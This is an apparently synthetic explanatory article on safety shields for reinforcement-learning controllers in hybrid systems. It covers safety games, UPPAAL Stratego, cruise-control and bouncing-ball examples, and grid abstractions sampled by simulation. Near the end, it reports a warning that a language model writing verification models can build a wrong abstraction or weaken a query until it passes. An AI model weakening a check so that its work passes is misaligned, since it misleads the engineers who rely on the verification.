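# Building safety shields for hybrid and stochastic systems by simulation and statistical model checking

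## Shields, hybrid systems and the tools to simulate them

A safety shield is a rule that gives, for each state of a system, the actions a controller may take if the system is to stay safe. Engineers mostly want shields for controllers that were not designed by hand, such as those produced by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, usually in a simulation, receives a numerical reward or cost after each one, and over many attempts settles on a strategy with a good average score. The method can handle systems too complex or too random for classical control design, but it optimises only the average, and a strategy with an excellent average can still occasionally fail badly.

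Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), trained a simulated car to drive clockwise around a block, with a penalty and a restart for every crash into a wall. Without a shield, the car's accumulated reward rose during training, but the car was still crashing at the end. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster.

The word "shield" comes from hardware design. For circuits too complicated to verify, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) attaching a small component that monitors the inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it would break one of a few critical rules. Their example is a traffic light where a highway meets a farm road. The light's controller can be arbitrarily complex, with sensors, timetables and traffic optimisation, while the shield enforces only three rules: the two roads never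 have green together, both turn red for an emergency vehicle, and green never passes from one road to the other without an all-red phase. Alshiekh and colleagues later applied the idea to learning agents. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* places shielding within the older field of supervisory control theory, where a high-level controller disables some of the actions of a lower-level one.

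An engineer can apply a shield during learning or after it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first a pre-shield and the second a post-shield. With a pre-shield, the agent chooses only among allowed actions and builds its strategy around them. A post-shield corrects the finished controller's unsafe choices, which can hurt performance because the controller learned without those corrections. Other authors use the terms differently. In the longer 2017 version of their paper, Alshiekh and colleagues distinguish a "preemptive" shield, which gives the agent a list of safe actions, from a "post-posed" one, which overrides an unsafe choice after the agent has made it. Both can operate during learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" for whether the shield acts before or after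 the agent chooses, so a result about post-shields in one paper may not carry over to another.

Many of the key papers on building shields by simulation come from Brorholt's group at Aalborg University. The university also develops UPPAAL, a family of tools for modelling and checking systems that evolve in time.

### A ball that must keep bouncing

The group's standard example is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. The ball's state consists of its height p in metres and its velocity v in metres per second. In the model of Brorholt and colleagues, the ball starts at rest at a random height between 7 and 10 metres. In the air, gravity lowers v by 9.81 every second, and p changes at the rate v. Hitting the ground reverses the ball's velocity and multiplies its speed by a random factor, uniformly distributed between 0.85 and 0.97.

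Every 0.1 seconds the player chooses whether to hit. A hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 metres up, and it drives the ball downwards. A ball falling at 4 m/s or less leaves the hit falling at exactly 4 m/s. A ball rising at speed v goes down at a random speed between 0.9v + 4 and v + 4. If the ball is already falling faster than 4 m/s, hitting it does nothing. The player has failed once the ball is "dead", meaning no more than a centimetre off the ground and moving at 1 m/s or less. (The group's newer tool, which Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, describe, uses nearly the same model but sends a ball that bounces too slowly into a state named Stop.)

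Each hit carries a penalty of 1 and a dead ball a penalty of 1,000. UPPAAL Stratego, the group's learning tool, used these penalties to find a strategy that needs about 48 hits in 120 seconds. The strategy isn't safe, despite the large penalty for a dead ball. Learning from a finite number of runs is imperfect, but even a perfect optimiser could choose an unsafe strategy. Suppose that skipping one hit adds a 1-in-2,000 chance of a dead ball. Skipping it avoids a penalty of 1 and adds 0.5 on average, so the strategy that takes the risk scores better. A larger penalty for a dead ball would make fewer risks worth taking, but skipping a hit would still improve the score whenever the added risk was small enough.

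Keeping the ball bouncing also requires hitting it early enough. Each bounce multiplies the height of the next peak by the square of the random factor, a value between 0.72 and 0.94. Without hits, a ball dropped from 7 metres may take anywhere from two to ten bounces to peak below 4 metres. After that no hit can reach it, and it will eventually stop bouncing. But it can be too late to save the ball even before then. If it is hit at the top of its flight at exactly 4 metres, it starts down at 4 m/s and reaches the ground at about 9.7 m/s. If the bounce keeps only 0.85 of that speed, the ball climbs back to about 3.5 metres, too low to be hit again, even though the hit was allowed and took effect.

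The ball is a hybrid system, meaning that its state changes both continuously, according to differential equations, and in sudden jumps. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) calls these changes flows and jumps. For the ball, free fall is a flow, and bounces and hits are jumps. Thermostats, gearboxes and pumps with on-off valves are also hybrid systems.

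A hybrid Markov decision process is a hybrid system with random behaviour in which a controller picks an action at each decision point. The time between decision points is the decision period, which is 0.1 seconds for the ball. A ball half a metre up and falling at 8 m/s lands after 0.06 seconds, loses a random share of its speed, and at the next decision point is between 0.28 and 0.32 metres high, rising at 6.9 to 7.9 m/s. The same state and action can therefore lead to a range of next states, with a probability distribution over them.

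A safety property is a set of acceptable states (here, all those in which the ball isn't dead), and a run is safe if it never leaves the set. In this framework a run is the sequence of states at the decision points, so safety is checked only at those points. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) note the same feature in an example in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, where safety matters only at discrete points in time. Checking only at decision points is harmless for the ball, because a dead ball stays dead. If a system could cross a limit and come back within one period, its model would need an extra variable to record the crossing.

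### The environment as an opponent

The method finds safe actions by treating the environment as an adversary. In a safety game, the controller picks an action, an opponent picks any of that action's possible outcomes, and the controller wins by never reaching an unsafe state. For the ball, the opponent chooses how much speed each bounce loses, and it can pick 0.85 every time if that does the most damage. The game considers only which outcomes are possible, not how probable they are, so its safety guarantee doesn't depend on chance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that this can be overly conservative, because very unlikely outcomes count as much as common ones.

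A computer solves the game backwards. It starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state in which the opponent can answer any action by the controller with a move that leads into the set. It repeats this step until there are no more states to add. States with a dead ball are in the set from the start. States in which the ball can no longer climb to 4 metres are added later, as is the state with the hovering ball described above. The controller can avoid failure forever from any remaining state, so these states are safe. In each safe state, the most permissive shield allows every action whose possible outcomes are all safe.

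Alshiekh and colleagues solved such a game for a 100-litre water tank. Its valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres flow in per second while it is open. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since the tank could otherwise overflow before the valve can close. Because they divided the water level into one-litre steps, the game had only 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

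The ball has infinitely many states and no such obvious steps. The natural approach is to divide the plane of heights and velocities into a grid of small cells and play the game on those. This requires working out, for each action in each cell, which cells the ball could be in 0.1 seconds later.

### Why exact answers are hard to get

Reachability questions, which concern the states a system can get to, are undecidable for hybrid systems in general, meaning that no algorithm answers all of them correctly. Henzinger and colleagues proved this by showing that a hybrid system can simulate a two-counter machine, a simple abstract computer. Any algorithm that settled reachability would then also settle whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible. Reachability is decidable for systems made only of clocks that tick at the same rate, but adding a single stopwatch that can pause makes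 it undecidable. Benerecetti, Faella and Minopoli, who also model control as a two-player game between a controller and its environment, conclude from this undecidability in *Automatic Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Hybrid Automata* (2011) that no exact finite abstraction exists even for their fairly simple class of systems.

The theorem is about runs of any length, so it does not fully settle the question for shields. The grid game only requires working out what can happen within one decision period, which is an easier problem. Benerecetti and colleagues cite a result that, for their class of systems, an algorithm can compute exactly which states are reachable within a fixed number of jumps.

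For the ball, too, the one-period question has an exact answer in principle. Brorholt and colleagues write it out for the case where the player doesn't hit and at most one bounce fits into the period. The ball can then get from one cell to another if 0.1 seconds of free flight from some starting point in the first cell end in the second. It can also get there if, for some starting point in the first cell, some landing time within the period and some factor between 0.85 and 0.97, the ball lands, rebounds with that share of its speed, and is in the second cell when the period ends. All the expressions are polynomials, so a method that Alfred Tarski published in 1948 can decide every question of this form. But its running time can grow doubly exponentially (as an exponential of an exponential) with the size of the formula, and a fine grid for the ball has millions of cells. If the equations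 contain trigonometric functions, as they do for a pendulum or a turning vehicle, even the one-period question is undecidable in general.

In practice, people approximate the transitions between cells. An overapproximation contains every real transition and perhaps some false ones, so a shield built on it is safe but may forbid too much, or may not exist at all. An underapproximation may lack some real transitions, so a shield built on it can allow an action that leads to an unsafe state.

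### Simulation, testing and proof

Simulation avoids the algebra, because a program that can run the model forward 0.1 seconds from a given point can find the next state however awkward the equations are. Brorholt and colleagues start such short simulations from evenly spaced points in each cell and record which cells they end in. If the simulator is numerically accurate, every transition found this way is real, but the simulations may miss some. The result is therefore an underapproximation, and a shield built from it may allow unsafe actions.

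Simulation can also be used to check the finished shield. Statistical model checking runs many random simulations, estimates the probability of an event from the share of runs in which it occurs, and reports a confidence interval. In *Statistical Model Checking for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, David, Du and colleagues (2012) applied it to an earlier version of the ball example, in which the ball is thrown against a wall and hit by a player who acts at random. They estimated the probability that the ball still bounces above a height of 4 after 12 time units. According to Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, the main advantage of the technique is that the system only has to be executable, so it can handle models far beyond the reach of exact analysis.

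Statistical model checking gives an answer that is only probably right, and it needs a very large number of runs when the answer has to be accurate. In its basic form it also needs properties that a run of fixed length can decide, so it can check "the ball survives 120 seconds" but not "the ball never dies".

Statistical model checking also works only on purely random systems, in which no choices are left open. A shield leaves open the choice among allowed actions, so the method can't test a shield on its own. The tester has to add a policy that picks among those actions, and the result applies to the shield and the policy together. Brorholt and colleagues use an agent that acts at random under the shield, reasoning that a trained agent may have learned to avoid danger and would barely test the shield.

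Unlike a proof, which covers every run the model can produce, a test covers only the runs it samples. If a failure occurs once in ten million runs, a test of a million runs will miss it about nine times out of ten. The safety game was meant to guarantee that failures are impossible. Passing such a test is strong evidence that they are rare, but weak evidence that they are impossible.

The case for simulated shields rests partly on the central proof by Brorholt and colleagues. They show that a shield that is safe in the game on cells is also safe for the original system, provided the game contains every real transition. Sampling can miss transitions, and they state that the resulting strategy is "not necessarily safe". The proof is still useful because it shows that the risk comes from the missing transitions.

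Controlled experiments measure how much those omissions matter. The experimenter changes one setting, such as the number of sample points per cell, keeps the rest fixed, and checks whether failures appear or disappear. The ball suits this work because it is small enough for guaranteed methods to build a shield for comparison, though results from a system with two variables and mild equations may not carry over to a harder one.

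Engineering case studies, such as a cruise control, a voltage converter and an oil pump, show whether the method works on practical problems and how much computing time it needs. However, there is less to check their results against. Only the ball example in the 2023 paper has a guaranteed shield for comparison, and the paper tests the industrial shields on the same kind of model that produced them. An error in the model would therefore affect both the shields and their tests. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield gives no protection against reaching it.

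## UPPAAL Stratego: solving a timed game for safety, then learning within it

In *Uppaal Stratego* (2015), David, Jensen and colleagues in the Aalborg group presented a tool that computes provably safe strategies and then looks for good ones among them. This was eight years before Brorholt and colleagues published their sampled shields. The tool combines UPPAAL Tiga, which solves games exactly, UPPAAL SMC, which runs random simulations, and a learning algorithm the group had published in 2014. Previously, users could do little with a strategy once Tiga had computed it. In Stratego, they can name a strategy in one query, then check, simulate or optimise the system "under" that strategy in later queries.

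Tiga works on timed games, which consist of locations joined by transitions, plus clocks that all run at the same rate. Some transitions belong to the controller and the rest to its opponent, and conditions on the clocks determine when each is possible. Clocks can take infinitely many values, but Tiga groups these into zones, which are sets defined by simple constraints such as "x is at most 5 and at least 2 more than y". Timed games are decidable, so Tiga needs no grid and no approximation as long as clocks are the only continuous variables. This restriction is severe because many quantities don't change at a fixed rate. For example, a clock can't represent the distance between two cars, which grows and shrinks at varying rates.

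The UPPAAL website has a toy example of how the parts work together. A traveller has to get from Aalborg to Sydney within 60 minutes. Cycling takes 42 to 45 minutes. Driving usually takes 20 minutes, but 1 time in 11 the car gets stuck in traffic and the trip can take 140. The train takes up to 35 minutes after a short wait, but 1 time in 11 it doesn't run, and the traveller has to wait for another or go home and choose again.

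| Strategy | Mean trip in minutes | Arrival within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | about 28 | about 97% |
| Safe (from the game) | about 33 | always |
| Fast (from learning) | 15.4 | about 94% |
| Fast, learned under the safe strategy | 22.4 | always |

Learning alone picks the car, which is fastest on average but late more often than choosing at random. The safe strategy allows the bike, and also the train as long as there is still time to go home and cycle. Learning under the safe strategy finds that the best of these options is to try the train first and keep the bike as a backup. The resulting strategy is safe by construction because it only makes choices that the safe strategy allows.

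### One model, two readings

The user draws one model, and Stratego interprets it in two ways. For a game query, it ignores probabilities and costs and treats each random choice in the model as a free choice by the opponent. For simulation and learning, it uses the probabilities and costs. If a strategy allows several actions, the simulator picks one uniformly at random.

Discarding probabilities doesn't affect the safety analysis, because solving a safety game requires only the set of possible outcomes, which *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) calls the support. Costs can be discarded too, since they record what happens without affecting it.

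Besides ordinary clocks, Stratego has "hybrid clocks", which can follow arbitrary differential equations. The game solver can't handle these, so it ignores them. If safety depends on a hybrid clock, the modeller has to supply a substitute that the solver can handle, typically an integer and a hand-written function that updates it at each decision point. The solver then proves safety for the substitute.

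### The cruise control, query by query

Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* describes the group's best-known example, also from 2015. A car called Ego follows a car called Front, and the distance between them must stay above 5 metres. Each car can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s² or hold its speed, and can travel at up to 20 m/s forwards and 10 m/s backwards. Ego's sensor has a range of 200 metres. Every second, Ego chooses its acceleration first and Front chooses second, so Front can pick whatever is worst for Ego.

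The model stores the distance twice, as a hybrid clock and as an integer. The clock changes at a rate equal to Front's speed minus Ego's. Once per second, a function updates the two speeds and adds the average of the old and new relative speeds to the integer.

The first query simulates a single 20-second run and plots both versions, which agree exactly at every whole second. Next, the model checker finds a run in which the distance falls to 5 or less when Ego can drive without restrictions. Statistical model checking then estimates that if Ego drives at random, the probability of a crash within 100 seconds is between 0.85 and 0.86, with 95% confidence. Most of the risk comes early in that period.

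The synthesis query is `strategy safe = control: A[] dist > 5`, where "A[]" means "in every state of every run". Tiga solves the game and stores the resulting strategy as "safe". This strategy lists all the actions that keep the distance above 5 whatever Front does, so it is effectively a most permissive shield. In ten simulated 100-second runs under the strategy, the cars never crash. Further queries compute the smallest possible distance at each relative speed. When Ego is closing in, this distance grows with the square of the closing speed, much as braking distance does.

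A safe strategy can still be useless as a cruise control, because Ego can always keep the distance above 5 by parking or driving backwards. The last step is therefore to learn a strategy under "safe" that minimises the distance added up over 100 seconds. Learning cuts the mean distance from 138 to 24. Relative speeds ranged from -22 to 30 under the safe strategy, but stay between -4 and 4 under the learned one, and the distance rarely exceeds 70.

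In the 2015 version of the tool, the model checker couldn't verify a learned strategy directly. David and colleagues explain that symbolic checking requires a strategy made up entirely of zones, and the learner's output has a different form. The argument that the learned cruise control is safe relies instead on the fact that it chooses only among actions that "safe" allows.

### From the integer distance to the real one

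Tiga has proved that the integer distance stays above 5. The proof does not cover the real distance, which was checked only by simulation in this example. That evidence is weak, because ten runs without a crash rule out, at 95% confidence, only crash rates above about 26% per run, and the comparison of the two distances covers one run of 20 seconds.

Algebra shows that the integer version is exact at every whole second if the cars start with whole-number speeds and a whole-number distance. During each second both accelerations are constant, so the relative speed changes at a steady rate and the distance changes by the average of the old and new relative speeds. The relative speed changes by an even number (-4, -2, 0, 2 or 4), so the sum of its old and new values is even and their average is a whole number. Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, in *Guaranteed safe controller synthesis for switched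 systems using analytical solutions*, also attribute the exact match to the parameters that the example's creators chose.

In slides on their work, Ashok and colleagues note that the original cruise strategy guarantees safety only at whole seconds. If Ego is 2 m/s faster than Front, and then Ego brakes while Front accelerates, the distance shrinks by half a metre in the first half second and returns to its old value after one full second. In general, if Ego is closing in at speed u and a relative acceleration a pulls the cars apart, the distance shrinks by u²/(2a) before it starts to grow.

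The dip is harmless in this model. With a relative acceleration of at most 4 m/s² and one-second periods, the distance dips at most half a metre below the smaller of its values at the start and end of the period. An integer above 5 is at least 6, so the real distance stays at 5.5 metres or more. The guarantee therefore carries over, but only because of this calculation, which is done outside the tool, and small changes to the model would break it. If the cars chose only every two seconds, the largest dip would be 2 metres, so a distance of 6 metres at both ends of a period could fall to 4 metres in between.

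Changing the accelerations from 2 to 1 m/s² would cause a different problem by introducing rounding errors. Suppose Ego is closing in on Front at 5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² until it matches Front's steady speed. In those five seconds the real distance shrinks by 12.5 metres. If integer division drops the fraction, as it does in C, the function subtracts 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 metres, a total of 10. The game could then end with an apparently safe distance of 6 metres when the cars are really 3.5 metres apart. Each of the five errors overstates the distance, and Tiga would still report success because its proof applies only to the integer values.

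Goorden and colleagues show how to restore the guarantee for a wider class of systems. They replace the single integer with a lower and an upper bound, and after every period they round the lower bound down and the upper bound up. They also bound the lowest and highest values within the period, so the true state always lies between the bounds. The method needs an exact formula for the motion that is differentiable and monotone, meaning that higher starting values never lead to lower later ones. For systems without such a formula, a set-based version of Euler's method can supply bounds, though often looser ones. Even for two cars, the synthesis needed a server with 100 GB of memory.

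The integer and continuous models of the distance share assumptions that more precise arithmetic can't correct. In both, cars change their acceleration instantly and Front never brakes harder than 2 m/s², and neither model tracks the distance beyond the sensor's range. If a real car in front brakes twice as hard, comparing the two models won't reveal the error.

### How the learner divides up the state space

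Continuous states are also a problem for the learning half of Stratego, which has to estimate the total future cost of each action in each state and can't keep a separate estimate for each of infinitely many states. *Synthesis of Safe, Optimal and Compact Strategies for Stochastic Hybrid Games* (Larsen, 2019) reports that the original learning method could also get stuck in local optima, strategies that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

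In *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball*, Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues (2019) replaced that method with online partition refinement, which divides the state space during learning. For each action, the learner starts with a single region containing every state. It simulates a run, then works back through it from the end. At each step, it updates the estimated cost for the region and action, using that step's cost plus the lowest estimated cost from the next state onwards.

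Meanwhile, the learner tests one candidate cut per dimension in every region, for example at a height of 5 metres. It keeps a running mean, variance and count of the cost estimates on each side of the cut, and after each new sample it compares the two sides using two heuristic measures. One compares the means, and the other can also detect a difference in spread. A single comparison is unreliable because the estimates fluctuate, so the learner keeps a score that gives more weight to recent comparisons. When the score passes a threshold, the learner splits the region in two.

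With the bouncing ball, a hit is wasted when the ball is below the minimum height and may be worthwhile when it is higher. The estimated cost of hitting should therefore differ above and below that height, so the learner is likely to split near it. It can leave large regions unsplit where position and speed make little difference to the cost.

Jaeger and colleagues tried two versions. Q-learning updates the cost estimates directly from the samples, while M-learning first estimates how often each region leads to each other region and at what cost, then computes the cost estimates from those figures. They trained each version 50 times on every problem. With one ball and 10,000 training runs, the median cost was 40 for Q-learning and 39 for M-learning, against 160 for the best of the older algorithms. With three balls, it was 128 and 250, against 9,283. In a three-car highway scenario, however,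 the older algorithms had the lowest median cost (6, against 8 and 14), and theirs was even lower with fewer training runs.

This refinement does not affect the safety guarantee, and Jaeger and colleagues write that their paper does not directly address the safety of learned strategies. When Stratego learns under a safe strategy, solving the game has already determined which actions are allowed in each state. The regions only help the learner find the allowed action with the lowest cost, so a badly placed cut raises the strategy's cost but cannot make it unsafe.

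Unless a safe strategy already limits the learner's choices, the regions offer no protection. The learner splits a region where average costs differ noticeably, and a rare disaster may barely change an average. A 1-in-2,000 risk of a dead ball adds 0.5 to the expected penalty. That difference can easily be lost in the noise, and the learner would then keep states with and without the risk in the same region.

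The theory behind the method also concerns only cost. If the best and worst transition probabilities and costs in each region are known, refining the partition gives bounds that converge to the optimal cost, at least over a limited number of steps and with continuous transition and cost functions. But computing those values is undecidable in general for stochastic hybrid systems, so the learner uses samples. Jaeger and colleagues leave open whether their online splitting converges.

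Safety limits how an engineer can store the strategy. For a version of the cruise control with guaranteed bounds, Stratego outputs a list of almost 6 million configurations, far too many for a small on-board computer. Ashok and colleagues turned the list into a decision tree with only 2,713 nodes, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on speeds and distance. At the end of each branch, the tree keeps only the actions that the strategy allows in every configuration there. Machine-learning programs usually choose by majority vote instead, which could select an action that is safe in most of those configurations but causes a crash in the others. The researchers also used formulas for the motion of the cars to build a tree by hand with just 25 nodes.

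### Recent uses, and the work left to the modeller

One of the more ambitious recent uses of Stratego is needle steering, in which a surgeon pushes a flexible needle with a slanted tip through soft tissue and steers it by rotating it. Nobody can predict exactly how the tissue will bend the needle. In *A provably safe controller for the needle-steering problem using online strategy synthesis*, Lehmann, Rogalla and colleagues (2025) present a controller that computes a strategy with Stratego, executes it, and compares the needle's tracked path with the plan. If the needle strays too far, the controller updates the model and computes a new strategy. A detection region surrounds each critical region, which the needle must never enter. If the needle reaches a detection region, or if no strategy exists from its current position, the controller pulls it back to an earlier position and tries again.

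They prove that this procedure is safe for their model of the regions. The proof depends on the needle always meeting a detection region before a critical one, so someone has to design and justify that layout. Lehmann and colleagues tested the controller in software simulations, using some parameters measured on a real needle in gelatin.

Many users of Stratego skip the safety game. Hasrat, Kang and Graulund (2025), in *Safe Failure Fraction Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems*, modelled a motor drive from the manufacturer Danfoss. They first used model checking to verify several properties, including that the motor switches off after the diagnostics detect a fault. Then they used Q-learning to raise the "safe failure fraction", a measure of how well a system detects dangerous faults, to the required 90%. In their model, a value of 0 or 1 determines whether the diagnostics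 detect a fault, and the learner selects the values that raise the fraction, so the result is weak evidence about how real diagnostics could detect more faults.

In *UPPAAi*, Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe UPPAAL 5.0, which combines the previously separate symbolic model checker, statistical model checker, Tiga and Stratego under a single modelling language. They also connected it to large language models, which write models and queries for UPPAAL to check. In one of their seven case studies, Anthropic's Claude modelled a storm water pond and used Stratego to learn when to open its outlet, with a heavy penalty for overflow but no shield. In simulation, the pond still overflowed on about 5.5% of days (± 3.9 percentage points).

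Probably no shield could prevent overflow in that model. The heaviest rain brings in 180 cubic metres per minute, but the fully open outlet releases only 120, and in a safety game the opponent could keep it raining that hard.

This kind of help makes writing models much faster, but the proof still applies only to the model. Dolog and colleagues warn that a language model can confidently construct the wrong abstraction, or weaken a query until it passes. A faulty integer update for the cruise control would be such a mistake, and Tiga could not detect it.

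Some systems don't allow such a neat update. The bouncing ball, for example, loses a random share of its speed at each landing, so no choice of units makes every possible outcome a whole number. A modeller would have to work out safe bounds by hand for every case, including bounces and hits, and then repeat this for the next system. Brorholt and colleagues replaced this work with short simulations, which they later also used to build a shield for the two cars.

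## From a continuous state space to a finite safety game

Brorholt and colleagues assume in their safety proof that the game on cells contains every real transition. Under that assumption, the definitions are short and a reader can solve a game with a few cells by hand.

In an invented example, a canoe is in a channel that runs from a still pond to a weir. Its state is its distance x from the pond in metres, and it must never reach the weir at x = 50. The current gets faster downstream and carries the canoe x/5 metres in each decision period, so a drifting canoe moves from x to 1.2x. Paddling moves the canoe back 6 metres, so it ends up at 1.2x − 6, or stops in the pond at x = 0 if that number is negative. Below 30 metres, paddling brings the canoe closer to the pond. At 30 it holds the canoe in place, and beyond 30 the canoe will go over the weir whatever the canoeist does. The safe states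 are therefore those from 0 to 30.

### Cells and transitions

A grid cuts each dimension of the state space into intervals of length γ, the granularity. In k dimensions, a cell is a box of the form

[p₁γ, (p₁ + 1)γ) × … × [pₖγ, (pₖ + 1)γ)

where p₁ to pₖ are whole numbers. Each interval includes its lower end but not its upper end, so every state s lies in exactly one cell, for which the usual notation is [s]. Halving γ multiplies the number of cells by 2 to the power k. For the bouncing ball, going from 0.02 to 0.01 raises it from 900,000 to 3.6 million. The group's newer tool, Uppaal Coshy, also lets the user choose a different γ for each dimension and shift the whole grid.

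The grid needs a dimension for every variable that affects safety. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is parked but lethal at high speed, so a grid over position alone would be useless for the car. The canoe's grid needs only its position, x, because x and the chosen action determine everything that happens next.

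The transition relation records which cells the system can move between:

C –a→ C′ if and only if there are s ∈ C and s′ ∈ C′ with T(s, a)(s′) > 0

Here T(s, a) is the probability density of the next state when the controller takes action a in state s. In words, action a leads from C to C′ if the system can move from at least one state in C to a state in C′ one decision period later. As before, only whether a transition is possible matters, though methods that accept a small probability of failure also need the transition probabilities.

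With γ = 10, the canoe has six cells. Drifting from cell 3, which runs from 20 up to 30 metres, takes the canoe somewhere between 24 and 36, so it leads to cells 3 and 4. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the game:

| Cell | Position in metres | Paddling leads to | Drifting leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 10 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 10 to 20 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 20 to 30 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 30 to 40 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
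| 5 | 40 to 50 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| 6 | 50 to 60 | past the weir | past the weir |

### Removing cells until nothing changes

Let φ be the set of acceptable states, which for the canoe means x < 50. The set of safe cells, W, is the largest set of cells that satisfies

W = {C : C ⊆ φ} ∩ {C : for some action a, every C′ with C –a→ C′ is in W}

A cell is safe if all its states are acceptable and at least one action leads only to safe cells. This definition is circular because W appears on both sides, and a set that satisfies such an equation is called a fixed point. There can be several fixed points: the empty set is always one, and for the canoe so are cell 1 alone and cells 1 and 2 together. The largest is the most useful because it rules out the fewest states. A largest one always exists because if the controller can stay inside each of two sets of cells, it can stay inside their union by using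 the same actions.

To find W, a computer starts with all the cells that lie entirely within φ. In each round, it removes the cells in which every action can lead outside the current set.

- At the start, the set contains cells 1 to 5.
- In round 1, cell 5 drops out, because both actions can lead to cell 6. Cell 4 stays for now, since it leads only to cells 4 and 5, and both were in the set when the round began.
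- In round 2, cell 4 drops out, because both actions can lead to cell 5.
- In round 3, cell 3 survives. Drifting can lead to cell 4, but paddling leads only to cells 2 and 3. No cell drops out, so the computation ends.

The safe cells are 1, 2 and 3, which cover the positions from 0 up to 30. The only safe state they leave out is x = 30. The match is this close because a cell boundary happens to fall at 30.

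After i rounds, the set contains exactly the cells from which the controller can survive another i periods in the game, so stopping early would give a shield that works for only a limited number of periods. Running to the end takes little computation once the transitions are known, because every round but the last removes at least one cell, and *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes a standard algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of the game.

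The most permissive shield follows directly from W:

ν(C) = {a : every C′ with C –a→ C′ is in W}

The most permissive strategy allows an action in a cell if every cell the action can lead to is safe. The canoeist may take either action in cells 1 and 2 but has to paddle in cell 3. The shielding papers take this idea from *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002), which studied it for a wider class of games. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a safety game has at most one most permissive strategy, and it depends only on the current position. Cano and colleagues note that it also interferes as little as possible, because it disables an action only when allowing that action would make safety impossible to guarantee. This is true of the game on cells, but the shield may still forbid actions that are harmless in the real system.

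If an action has no recorded successors, the formula's condition that every successor is safe is trivially true, so the shield allows the action. Cano and colleagues rule this out by requiring at least one successor for every state and action. On a grid, the problem arises at the edges, where the system can leave the area that the cells cover. Brorholt and colleagues add a dummy cell for everything outside the grid, which leads only back to itself. In Uppaal Coshy, the user can count the dummy cell as safe or unsafe, let the tool decide by sampling states outside the grid, or keep the default, which is to report an error. This choice affects which actions the shield allows. If leaving the grid counts as unsafe, the shield for the bouncing ball forbids hitting the ball when it is already very fast, since a hit could take it off the grid.

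### Why a shield for the cells works for the states

The central theorem of Brorholt and colleagues is that if ν is a shield for the game on cells, then σ(s) = ν([s]) is a shield for the original system. In each state, σ allows whatever ν allows in that state's cell.

Suppose the system is in a state s in a safe cell C, and the controller takes an action a that the shield allows. Chance then determines the next state s′, which lies in some cell C′. Since a can lead from a state in C to a state in C′, the game contains the transition C –a→ C′. The shield allows a only if every transition from C under a leads to a safe cell, so C′ is safe. Therefore s′ is acceptable, and the controller again has at least one allowed action. By induction, the system never leaves the safe cells, whatever the random outcomes.

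The proof requires the system to start in a safe cell, but it doesn't depend on the equations of motion or the shape of the cells. *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (Liu, 2018) uses the same kind of induction for a larger family of requirements, including "eventually reach the goal".

The shield also depends on correctly identifying the system's current cell, since a faulty position reading could make it apply the rule for the wrong one. Liu shows how to allow for this when measurements are off by at most ε and the gap between two nearby states grows by at most a factor L in one period. The shield still works if the game allows for a disturbance of (L + 1)ε in every step and treats states within ε of an unacceptable one as unacceptable. The canoe has L = 1.2, so a possible error of 1 metre in its position requires an allowance of 2.2 metres.

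### The premise that sampling gives up

The proof fails if the game lacks a transition that the real system can make, because the shield may then allow an action without accounting for one of its outcomes. In the canoe game, paddling leads from cell 4 to cell 5 only if the canoe is at least 38⅓ metres from the pond. A simulation from the middle of the cell starts at 35 metres and ends at 36, so it misses this transition.

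Suppose this transition is missing. Paddling in cell 4 then appears to lead only back to cell 4, so the cell survives round 2. The shield allows paddling there and, since cell 4 counts as safe, also allows drifting in cell 3. A canoe at 29 metres may drift to 34.8. The canoeist then paddles, as the shield requires, but the canoe slips back to 35.8, 36.9, 38.3, 40.0 (just inside cell 4) and 41.9 metres. It is now in cell 5, where the shield allows nothing, and it goes over the weir three periods later even if the canoeist keeps paddling. Missing a transition from cell 4 therefore also makes the shield wrong in cell 3, even though all the transitions recorded there are correct.

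Omitting a transition is sometimes harmless. If the game lacked the transition from cell 3 to cell 2 under paddling, the shield would be the same, because cell 2 is safe anyway. But nobody can assume this in advance. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) proved in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* that every controller designed for the cells is guaranteed to behave on the real system only in ways that are possible in the game if and only if the game contains every real transition. Recent work on guaranteed controllers keeps this condition. For example, *CSymPlan* (2026), which plans movements for robot arms, requires the successors in the finite model to include every cell that the real arm can reach.

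Extra transitions do not invalidate the proof, which requires only that all the real ones are present. Brorholt and colleagues find the transitions by simulation, which can miss real ones, so their theorem's premise is no longer guaranteed.

### What the cells cost

Even with perfect transitions, the game can reject states that are safe. With cells of 20 metres instead of 10, the canoe has only three: 0 to 20, 20 to 40 and 40 to 60. The last cell contains the weir, so all of it counts as unsafe from the start, including the stretch before the weir. Round 1 removes the whole middle cell because a canoe at 39 metres can't avoid slipping past 40, although a canoe in the upstream half would be safe. Only the first cell is left, and the shield forbids drifting anywhere in it, even 1 metre from the pond, because a canoe at 19 metres would drift into the middle cell.

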